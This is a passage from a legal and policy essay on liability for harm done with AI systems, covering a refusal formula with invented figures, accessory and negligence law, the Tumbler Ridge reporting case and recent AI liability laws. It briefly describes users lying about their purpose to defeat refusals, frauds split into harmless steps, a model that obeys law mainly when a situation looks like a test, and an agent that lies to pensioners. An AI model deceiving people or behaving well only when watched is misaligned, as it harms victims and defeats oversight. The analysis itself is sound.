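The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. A helpful answer gives each honest person 1 unit of benefit, and a successful fraud does 10,000 units of harm.

| Request | *p* | *u* | Benefit | Added harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do fraudsters pretend to be a bank?" | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Answer |
| The same question from people who say they want to cheat pensioners | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 100 | Refuse |
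| "Ring these customers and tell them you are from their bank's security department" | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.999 | 6 | Refuse |

Stating a criminal purpose raises *p*, but not to 1, because some people who do so are joking, writing a novel or testing the model. Even if half of the people who state such a purpose are harmless, the added harm is still 200 times the benefit.

Asking the model to make the calls changes *u*, because a fraudster who has the whole job done for him is much more likely to succeed than one who has read an explanation. The people who ask for this are as honest on average as those who asked the general question, since real banks also phone their customers.

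The formula also gives the share of requesters who mean harm above which the model should refuse. That share is about one in 201 for the explanation, which has an uplift of 0.02, and one in 6,001 for the calls, which have an uplift of 0.6. One in 1,000 falls between the two, so the model should give the same group of people the explanation but refuse the calls.

These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. For example, the benefit probably differs between rows, because a bank gains far more from a model that makes 200 calls than from one that describes how such calls work. If the bank gains a little over six times as much, the third result changes to "answer". That result also changes if the service has checked its customers and only one in 10,000 is a fraudster, so a bank that has proved who it is should be able to get its calls made.

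### Whether the user's free choice should count

In the second row, the harm happens only if the user then commits the fraud. Someone who shares Kadish's view of free choice might discount *H* when the harm depends on another person's decision.

But *u* already reflects part of that choice. If most people who ask for a script never use it, the script adds less to the chance of a fraud, and *u* is smaller. Discounting *H* because the user might change his mind would count the same fact twice. *H* also doesn't depend on whether a model or a man reads the pensioner the script, because she loses the same savings either way.

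The remaining argument is that a helper is less at fault for harm that somebody else chooses to do. German law reflects this idea. For offences that do not carry life, it caps a helper's prison term at three quarters of the maximum. If a developer multiplied *H* by three quarters, the threshold for the general question would move from about one ill-meaning requester in 201 to one in 151, which would change few decisions. The developer would have to ignore more than 99.5% of the harm to reverse the refusal in the second row.

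A discount changes the decision only for requests near the threshold. If one in 100 of the people asking the general question were a fraudster, the added harm would be 2 and the model should refuse, but it would answer if *H* were cut by slightly more than half. A developer that wants the model to answer in such cases can more easily defend giving more weight to *B* than discounting *H*. Adults have an interest in learning about the world without having to prove that they are harmless, and that interest counts as a benefit.

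The argument for a discount does not apply when the user's choice is not free. A child asking about overdoses, or a man who believes his neighbour is poisoning him, may do exactly what the model suggests. The rule in *Kennedy* makes an exception for such people, and a refusal policy should do the same. This means *p* has to include users who are at risk themselves as well as those who might harm others.

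### Guilt is a poor guide to prevention

Developers writing a refusal policy want to predict what will happen next. It may be a mistake to do this with a theory of guilt, which courts use to judge what a person did and what was in their mind.

The bomb calculation shows how criminal liability and the formula can diverge. In English law, a person who works out the volume for a self-declared bomber may be guilty even though the bomber could have done it himself. The formula counts only the harm that the answer adds. With the figures in the illustration, it would allow an answer even if half of the people asking were bombers, as long as the uplift was below one in 10,000, which is probably true of a sum that any calculator can do. A bomb could do much more harm than a fraud, but if the true uplift is zero, the formula allows the answer however great the harm.

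OpenAI's rule is still sensible. Someone who announces that he is building a bomb will probably ask for more than geometry, and a model that has helped with his first question is in a worse position to refuse the fifth. Refusing also does very little harm, because people with an innocent reason to ask can leave out the announcement. But this defence depends on what happens over the whole conversation, and a developer who refuses such requests only because helping feels like complicity should expect to prevent few bombs.

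The opposite problem is more serious. If a deployer splits a fraud into harmless steps, a person who unknowingly helped with one of them would be innocent. Under the formula, the model should also answer, because nearly everyone who wants a list of names sorted by age has a good reason. No rule about individual requests can solve this, so a developer that wants to catch such a deployer has to look at the deployer's account.

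The legal roles are therefore only a rough guide to *p*, the share of requesters who mean harm, and *u*, the uplift the model gives them. The uplift is usually large when the model performs the act itself, and a large share of requesters mean harm when the request has an evident harmful purpose. Where a role and the likely effects support different decisions about refusal, a developer should generally follow the effects.

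### The people who meant no harm

A refusal affects everyone who sends the message. In the third row of the illustration, 999 of every 1,000 senders are honest, and the model refuses all 999 because of one fraudster.

A court could not use this reasoning to convict 1,000 people because one of them is guilty. But a refusal is not a punishment, and someone whose model refuses to phone his customers can phone them himself. A pharmacist who won't sell large quantities of a drug without a prescription applies that rule to most of her customers, and few of them feel accused.

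Refusals still burden legitimate users, and the burden may fall repeatedly on the same people. A novelist who writes about crime, or a bank employee who trains colleagues to spot fraud, will ask suspicious-looking questions every week. If the model often refuses them, they lose much more than somebody who asks once out of curiosity, and an average benefit of 1 does not show that difference. Partial answers help. The model could give the bank employee a description of the usual tricks, and perhaps a short example with the account details left blank, without phoning anyone itself.

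Refusals also achieve less if the user can get the same answer elsewhere, though the test by Tech Against Terrorism suggests that a web search often doesn't give it. Developers should be careful with this argument, because if each one assumes that another's model will answer, they could all end up answering any request.

Restraint may not attract customers either. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

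### Limits that no argument can move

The formula works tolerably well for fraud, which happens every day and leaves victims researchers can count. It works badly for catastrophes because nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten. Suppose one requester in a million wants to build a biological weapon, an answer raises his chance of success by one in 1,000, and the harm from a successful attack is a billion times the benefit of answering an honest requester. The expected harm of answering is then about equal to the benefit. If the true share of attackers is ten times higher, the expected harm is ten times the benefit, and if it is ten times lower, the expected harm is a tenth of the benefit.

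Users can also change a formula's result by lying to the model. A person who wants the weapon can claim to work on vaccines, and if the model accepts the claim, its estimate of *p* falls. Users may try the same story in thousands of conversations, and somebody will eventually find a version that works. Under a fixed refusal, users have no reason to invent a better story because no story changes the response.

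For that reason OpenAI gives its most important prohibitions "root" authority, which neither deployers nor users can override. Deployers and users can change the model's behaviour under most of the other rules. If someone makes a moral or logical argument for setting aside a root rule, the model should generally decline to debate it. Anthropic has had to make a similar choice. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* notes that Claude's constitution discusses whether to use rules or principles.

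Fixed limits will sometimes make a model wrongly refuse someone, such as a real vaccine researcher, and the rest of us may be slightly worse off. Fixed limits are easiest to justify where the harm is enormous, the honest users are few and those users have other ways to get help. Parliament made a comparable choice about image generators for child abuse material. Such limits are much harder to justify for ordinary crimes. A developer that absolutely barred its model from discussing fraud would mostly hinder people trying to avoid fraud.

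### Teaching models to obey the law

One proposal would replace much of this with a simpler instruction to obey the law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, the law should require AI agents to be designed to refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this feature "AI henchmen".

Their main worry is that a government could replace its officials with AI agents that follow any order. A government that wants to do something unlawful now needs officials to carry it out, and some of them will object, leak or resign. Even the East German border guards had to decide whether to fire. Obedient agents would remove that check, and suing afterwards may not help, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

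O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, much as it does on companies. Older proposals assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read a statute and reason about it, and could consult a lawyer in a hard case. They also think aligning a model with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with values a company has chosen.

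A familiar problem with giving machines duties is that a model has no mental element. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) largely avoids this problem by observing that agents that act in the world will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. A developer can train a model not to defraud people without settling whether the model could be guilty of fraud.

It is less certain that the training will work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which responds to O'Keefe and colleagues, examines whether aligning models with law is technically feasible, as well as the legal basis for it. The purchasing experiment gives some reason for doubt, because the models had the regulation in their instructions and usually mentioned it when they broke it. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that putting a rule in the prompt is not enough. A model might also obey the law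 mainly when a situation looks like a test. A government should want better evidence than a demonstration of good behavior before it gives such agents any power, though neither problem makes the aim a bad one.

The law is also an imperfect guide to what is harmful. Many cruel acts are legal, some harmless ones are illegal, and a few governments have laws that a decent official would refuse to enforce. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by concentrating on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Few people would object, for example, to an agent that refuses to commit extortion.

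Complicity is harder, because whether help is illegal depends on what the helper knows and wants. A model told only to obey the law could reason that it may help a burglar, because the Model Penal Code requires an accomplice to want the crime to happen and the model wants nothing. Its developer therefore has to tell it to act as the law would require of a human helper who had read the same conversation, and has to choose which country's law applies to that human. The German rule is the better one to copy for a model that talks to millions of strangers and wants nothing from them, because it depends mainly on the risk that the helper recognises.

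## What the allocation of roles implies for deployers and developers

Somebody has to look at a deployer's account as a whole to catch a fraud that he has split into harmless steps, and the law of accessories gives companies little reason to do that. A developer with thousands of business customers usually knows only that a few of them must be criminals. If its staff never find out which ones, they may be careless, but carelessness does not make anyone an accessory. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this problem, because it requires a suspicion about something in particular.

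But the companies may be the only honest parties who can stop the fraud in time. The pensioners cannot see who is behind the call, and the police usually hear about it after the money is gone.

### Liability for one's own fault

Courts can instead ask whether a company ran its own business with reasonable care, whatever it thought of its customers' crimes. They have done this in civil cases for a long time. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank, put the test as a formula. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

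*B* < *P* × *L*

Lawyers now usually judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose 5,000 deployers ask a developer for a feature that makes mass calls in a synthetic voice, and five of them are fraudsters who will each steal £200,000. The expected loss is £1 million, and checking all the applicants at £20 each costs £100,000. If the check catches half of the fraudsters, it saves £500,000, and a developer that skips it is careless even if it has never heard of any of the five. A check that catches only one fraudster in 20 saves £50,000, so the developer can reasonably do without it. A court could ask a real developer for its own figures.

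Carelessness normally makes a company liable for compensation. To convict it of a serious crime, prosecutors usually have to show at least that somebody saw the risk, and even that is enough only for some harms. A company that recklessly causes a death may be guilty of homicide, but English law has no general offence of recklessly enabling a fraud. The pensioners therefore depend on civil claims or on a statute written for cases like theirs.

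### When a known risk becomes recklessness

The prosecution of Ford over the Pinto shows how much a court may require before it convicts a company. According to Just Security, prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous and left it alone to save money. The jury did not think this amounted to criminal recklessness. The timing also helped Ford, because a key amendment to Indiana's homicide law had been in force for only 41 days when the crash happened in August 1978. Prosecutors therefore had to concentrate on what Ford failed to do in those weeks, and Ford had already announced a recall.

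After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, Arizona prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming programme. She could have braked, but she had not designed the car or decided that one person should watch it for hours. If criminal law reaches only the last human in the chain, the users and couriers in AI cases can expect similar treatment.

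Marjorie Knoller's case had the opposite outcome because the warnings she received were so specific. People told her that her two dogs had killed livestock, and others advised her to muzzle and train them. The dogs bit one neighbour and lunged at a pregnant woman. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to control them, but she kept walking them unmuzzled through her apartment building, where they killed another neighbour.

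A jury convicted her of murder, and three courts then disagreed about what she had to have known to be guilty of it. The trial judge required knowledge that death was highly probable. The Court of Appeal would have accepted conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury. In 2007 the California Supreme Court chose a test between the two, requiring awareness that she was endangering someone's life. A judge applied that test the following year and restored the murder conviction.

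The warnings to Knoller mattered because each one removed an excuse. She knew from the early ones that the dogs were dangerous, and from the advice about muzzles that she had a cheap remedy. After two dozen more incidents, she could hardly claim she thought her own precautions were working. Ford's executives had more general knowledge, of a fault in well over a million cars, and the company had begun to act on it.

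Suppose hospitals tell a developer that its chatbot is describing a lethal dose of a painkiller as safe. After one report, the developer knows of the risk and should investigate. If a manager has read ten reports of the same mistake and still refuses to release a filter that an engineer built in a day, his position is close to Knoller's. Just Security sets the threshold at about this point. In its view, prosecutors would probably need to show that the company received repeated, credible warnings of specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible and widely recognised safeguards. A company that suppresses its staff's warnings would also be at risk.

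A court should, however, do more than count the warnings. Thirty incidents involving two dogs are a lot, but a chatbot with a billion users will produce thirty alarming conversations within hours. The number matters much more if all the reports concern one fault that somebody could have fixed.

### Matching duties to control and knowledge

A developer knows how its model behaves in tests but may never deal with a user. The deployer knows who its users are and what they pay for, and the user knows what he wanted. The table lists what each could reasonably be required to do.

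| Duty | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests the model for serious misuse before release and after major changes | Tests the finished product with the kind of people who will use it | Tries an agent on a small task before giving it money or contacts |
| Customer checks | Checks deployers who want risky features, such as mass calling | Checks users who want to contact strangers in an organisation's name | Gives his real identity and purpose when a risky feature requires them |
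| Monitoring across conversations | Looks for patterns across a deployer's account | Looks for patterns across a user's conversations | Reads enough of the log to know what the agent is doing for him |
| Response to warnings | Investigates, fixes the model and tells deployers | Investigates complaints and suspends the account if necessary | Stops the agent and corrects what it got wrong |
| Records | Keeps test results and the reasons for decisions about known risks | Keeps logs long enough for victims to trace a call | Keeps his instructions |
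| Shut-off | Can cut off a deployer | Can stop any agent and lock any account | Can stop his own agent |

A company that both trains and offers a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has the duties in the first two columns. A publisher of open weights can do little after release, so it should test more thoroughly beforehand, particularly for very large-scale harms.

Users' duties should stay light. People who ask a popular product to sort their invoices should not have to audit it, and they can rarely test a model's important properties. Their duties grow when they give the agent their bank details and let it write to strangers.

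Customer checks can also be limited to the features that fraudsters need. A bakery that wants help with its menus can sign up with an email address, but a firm that wants to phone 10,000 people over seventy should have to prove its identity. Monitoring across conversations is the best defence against a fraud split into individually harmless steps, but it is also the most intrusive duty in the table.

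Companies are unlikely to keep good records voluntarily, because the records may be used as evidence against them. But records can also clear a company that did nothing wrong. If a deployer's records show that it received one vague complaint and answered it within a day, it can rebut a later claim that it ignored ten complaints.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

It is harder to decide whether a company that notices a dangerous user must tell the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, eight months before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, when it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account without reporting her. According to Mother Jones (2026), she had described scenarios involving gun violence. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had considered a referral, but that the account had not met the company's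 threshold.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public. It is still unclear whether the company's systems ever flagged that account. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that OpenAI has declined to answer this question from a journalist who reviewed much of the chat history.

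OpenAI has since changed its rules. Its reviewers can now report a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and they consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. O'Leary says that under these rules the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister wanted more and asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

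American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, because companies would then be afraid to make them. In those courts, the families' lawyers generally couldn't treat the new criteria as an admission of negligence, as they would like to. They may still be able to use the criteria to help show that a stricter rule was feasible, if OpenAI disputes that.

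Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the new complaints allege OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part and says the executive whom the complaints blame was not involved. How much blame the company deserves depends heavily on which account is true. Reviewers who applied a threshold in good faith may have made a reasonable decision that turned out terribly. An executive who overruled the investigators to protect the company's image would have ignored specific advice from the people he employed to give it, much as Knoller ignored specific warnings.

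On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits. It argued that it lacks the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient, but nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger.

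OpenAI's lawyers have a point, since a therapist knows his patient, and the therapist in *Tarasoff* also knew whom his patient meant to kill. But OpenAI employed people to judge whether users were dangerous, and they had read Van Rootselaar's messages. By the company's own count, the chatbot turned her down over 1,800 times and suggested on more than 500 occasions that she see a professional. These figures are evidence of working safeguards, but they also suggest that OpenAI's own system produced many reasons to look at her again, although the total does not show how many of the refusals concerned violence.

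### The privacy objection

Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that AI companies should not set their own thresholds for reporting. Banks must report suspected money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient seriously threatens others. But an AI company that makes the wrong decision about reporting faces no comparable penalty.

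In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) fears that a duty to report users to the police would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and would send the police after innocent people. He also doubts that the duty would stay limited to chatbots, because technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and private documents. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria for reporting and the number of reports they make, and let governments set a common standard if the criteria prove too strict.

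Invented figures can show how serious this objection is. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning a killing and discuss it. A very good system flags 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 100,000 people. Human reviewers then clear 99% of the people wrongly flagged and none of the 90. The police receive 1,090 reports, about 1,000 of which concern people who were not planning a killing. Banks already report too much because they face penalties only for reporting too little. British firms file more than 800,000 reports of suspicious financial activity a year, many of them mainly to protect themselves.

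Canada's government has so far come closer to Geist's position. Its Bill C-34, as Parliament published it at first reading, would require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The company would have to disclose its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how often it had notified them. The bill's chapter on chatbots does not require companies to notify the police. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year.

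Parliament could meet much of Geist's objection by requiring a report only when a trained reviewer has already read the conversation and concluded that somebody's life is in real danger. If the plaintiffs' account is true, that rule would have required OpenAI to give Van Rootselaar's name to the police in June 2025, without requiring it to read anything more. But the rule would also give a careless company a reason to employ fewer reviewers. Parliament would therefore have to set a minimum standard for review as well, which would bring back some of the surveillance that worries Geist.

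### Six legal designs

Legislators have so far disagreed about what should trigger a company's liability and how much its state of mind should matter. The table compares five laws and one proposal.

| Law | Trigger | Mental element | Defence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Somebody sues a party that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed him | Depends on the claim | The defendant cannot say that the AI acted autonomously, but can dispute causation and foreseeability or blame others | In force since January 2026; civil |
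| Texas's TRAIGA | Developing or deploying AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Intent | Somebody else misused the system, or the company found the violation through its own testing; 60 days to put it right | In force since January 2026; civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a decision and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | No intention to cause harm required | The distortion came from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee | Applies since February 2025; fines |
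| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product, including software, causes death, injury or damage to property or data | None | For example, nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time | Due in national law on 9 December 2026; civil |
| Britain's failure to prevent fraud | An employee, agent or other associate of a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it or its clients | None for the organisation, but the associate must be guilty | Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud | In force since September 2025; criminal |
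| Florida's proposal | A company's AI product participates in a crime | Not specified | Not specified | Announced in September 2026; no bill yet |

AB 316 is the most modest of these because it creates no new claim and only removes a defense, which at least one company had already tried. In 2024 Air Canada told a British Columbia tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site, as Just Security recounts. AB 316 rules out that kind of argument in California, for the user as well as the companies.

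TRAIGA, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, resembles the law of accessories in requiring intent. It would cover someone who built a chatbot to talk people into suicide, but not a company that never intended its agreeable chatbot to do so. Companies that test their own products get a defence, so TRAIGA at least does not punish them for looking for problems.

The European ban goes further. The fraud service breaks it by deceiving pensioners into transferring their savings. A companion chatbot that reinforces a delusion is a harder case. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to hurt anyone, but a regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique, and a general tendency to agree with people may not be one.

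The AI Act also gives deployers some of the duties in the earlier table. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, stop using it if it becomes dangerous, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. These duties cover only systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and not an ordinary AI office assistant that someone uses to commit fraud. The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties until December 2027.

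Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person does not have to show that anybody was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and will sometimes presume a defect that would be too difficult to prove. The directive covers medically recognised psychological illness, which could matter in cases about chatbots and suicide. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a pensioner who has lost only her savings cannot claim under it.

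Florida's proposal is the most ambitious but the least complete. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that it could cover any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, including those with practical control over its training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that the state could suspend a company's business in Florida, and that legislators will not consider a bill before March unless there is a special session.

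The attorney general's office has not said what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. If prosecutors had to prove that the company meant to help with the crime, the new law would add little to the old one, but if they had to prove nothing about its state of mind, a company could be guilty because its chatbot told a future murderer when the student union was busy. James Uthmeier's questions suggest a standard between these two. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* quotes him asking what executives had designed and how aware they were of the crimes. An offence of knowingly leaving a specific danger in place would fit those questions, and Knoller's case offers a model for it.

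### Who pays the pensioners

In the ordered fraud, how much the pensioners recover depends heavily on the choice of design. Suppose the fraud takes place in California. The user told the model to pose as the pensioners' bank, so he owes them their money, but he has probably spent it. The pensioners sue the deployer that offered the model for office work, and its developer. AB 316 stops both companies from arguing that the model made the calls by itself. They can still argue that the user ordered the fraud, and that California courts rarely award negligence damages to strangers whose only loss is financial. The pensioners would probably recover little from either company.

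AB 316 helps the pensioners more if the user asked only for a lawful way to raise money and the model chose to lie. Nobody has committed a crime in that case, but the law stops the user from defending himself by saying that the AI did it. He is liable because he used the agent and kept the money it raised. The pensioners can reclaim whatever he still has of that money, and they can argue that he carelessly let the agent make false statements in his name, as Air Canada did with its chatbot.

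In England, the offence of failing to prevent fraud does not make the deployer liable for the fraud the user ordered. The user is a customer of the deployer and performs no services for it, so he is not its associate. Now suppose that he sells policies for a large insurer and has the model pose as the pensioners' bank to persuade them to buy. He commits fraud to benefit his employer, and the insurer is guilty too unless it had reasonable procedures in place to prevent fraud. These might include limiting what its agents can say, listening to a sample of calls and following up complaints. Prosecutors need not show that any manager knew of the fraud. The insurer pays a fine to the state, and a court can also order it to compensate the pensioners.

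If the salesman asked the model only to sell more policies, and suspected nothing when it began to lie, the insurer does not commit the offence. The offence requires a guilty associate, and a model cannot be one because it is not a person. Parliament wrote the offence to make companies supervise their staff, but a company that replaces its sales staff with AI agents has fewer people who could commit the underlying fraud. Parliament could correct this by also making companies liable for false statements by their automated systems, with the same defence of having reasonable procedures.

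### The case against broad liability

Broad liability could make companies monitor all their users. A developer that had to pay for every crime committed with its model would read as many conversations as it could and refuse any request that looked odd. The defence of reasonable procedures limits this, because a company that has done enough can stop, but companies rarely know in advance what a court will consider enough, and their lawyers will tell them to do more. Regulators can help by stating what is not required, for instance that a deployer need not read the conversations of users who have no access to payments, mass messaging or synthetic voices, unless it has received a specific warning.

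Publishers of open models also object that they cannot monitor or switch off copies that strangers run on their own computers. If they were liable for all the harm those copies cause, only companies that keep their models on their own servers could afford to operate, and researchers and small businesses would lose tools they can inspect and adapt. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that publishes weights to attract customers may not qualify. A fairer general rule would hold publishers to the duties they can perform, mainly testing before release, and treat anyone who retrains a model for fraud as the developer of the new version. That rule is much harder to justify for a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, because the decision to release it may be the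 last chance to prevent that.

The most basic objection is to punishment without fault. Krook would make developers criminally liable for public harm and systemic risks even without proof of a guilty mind. He draws on Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 and thought society must either ban machines whose makers cannot predict their behavior or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. Product liability already offers a third option, in which the maker pays for the damage without being treated as a criminal. A conviction condemns the offender, which a company does not deserve if it tested its model properly, responded to every warning and was unlucky.

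Krook could reply that criminal law already contains many offences that require no guilty mind, in areas such as food safety and consumer protection. Those offences often come with a defence for businesses that took proper care, which Tesco relied on when one of its shops overcharged for washing powder. With such a defence, the company is punished for its own fault in taking poor precautions rather than for its customer's crime. Florida's legislators could adopt the same rule in March, but a criminal law cannot apply retroactively, so OpenAI's lawyers would not have to explain under it what precautions the company took before April 2025.
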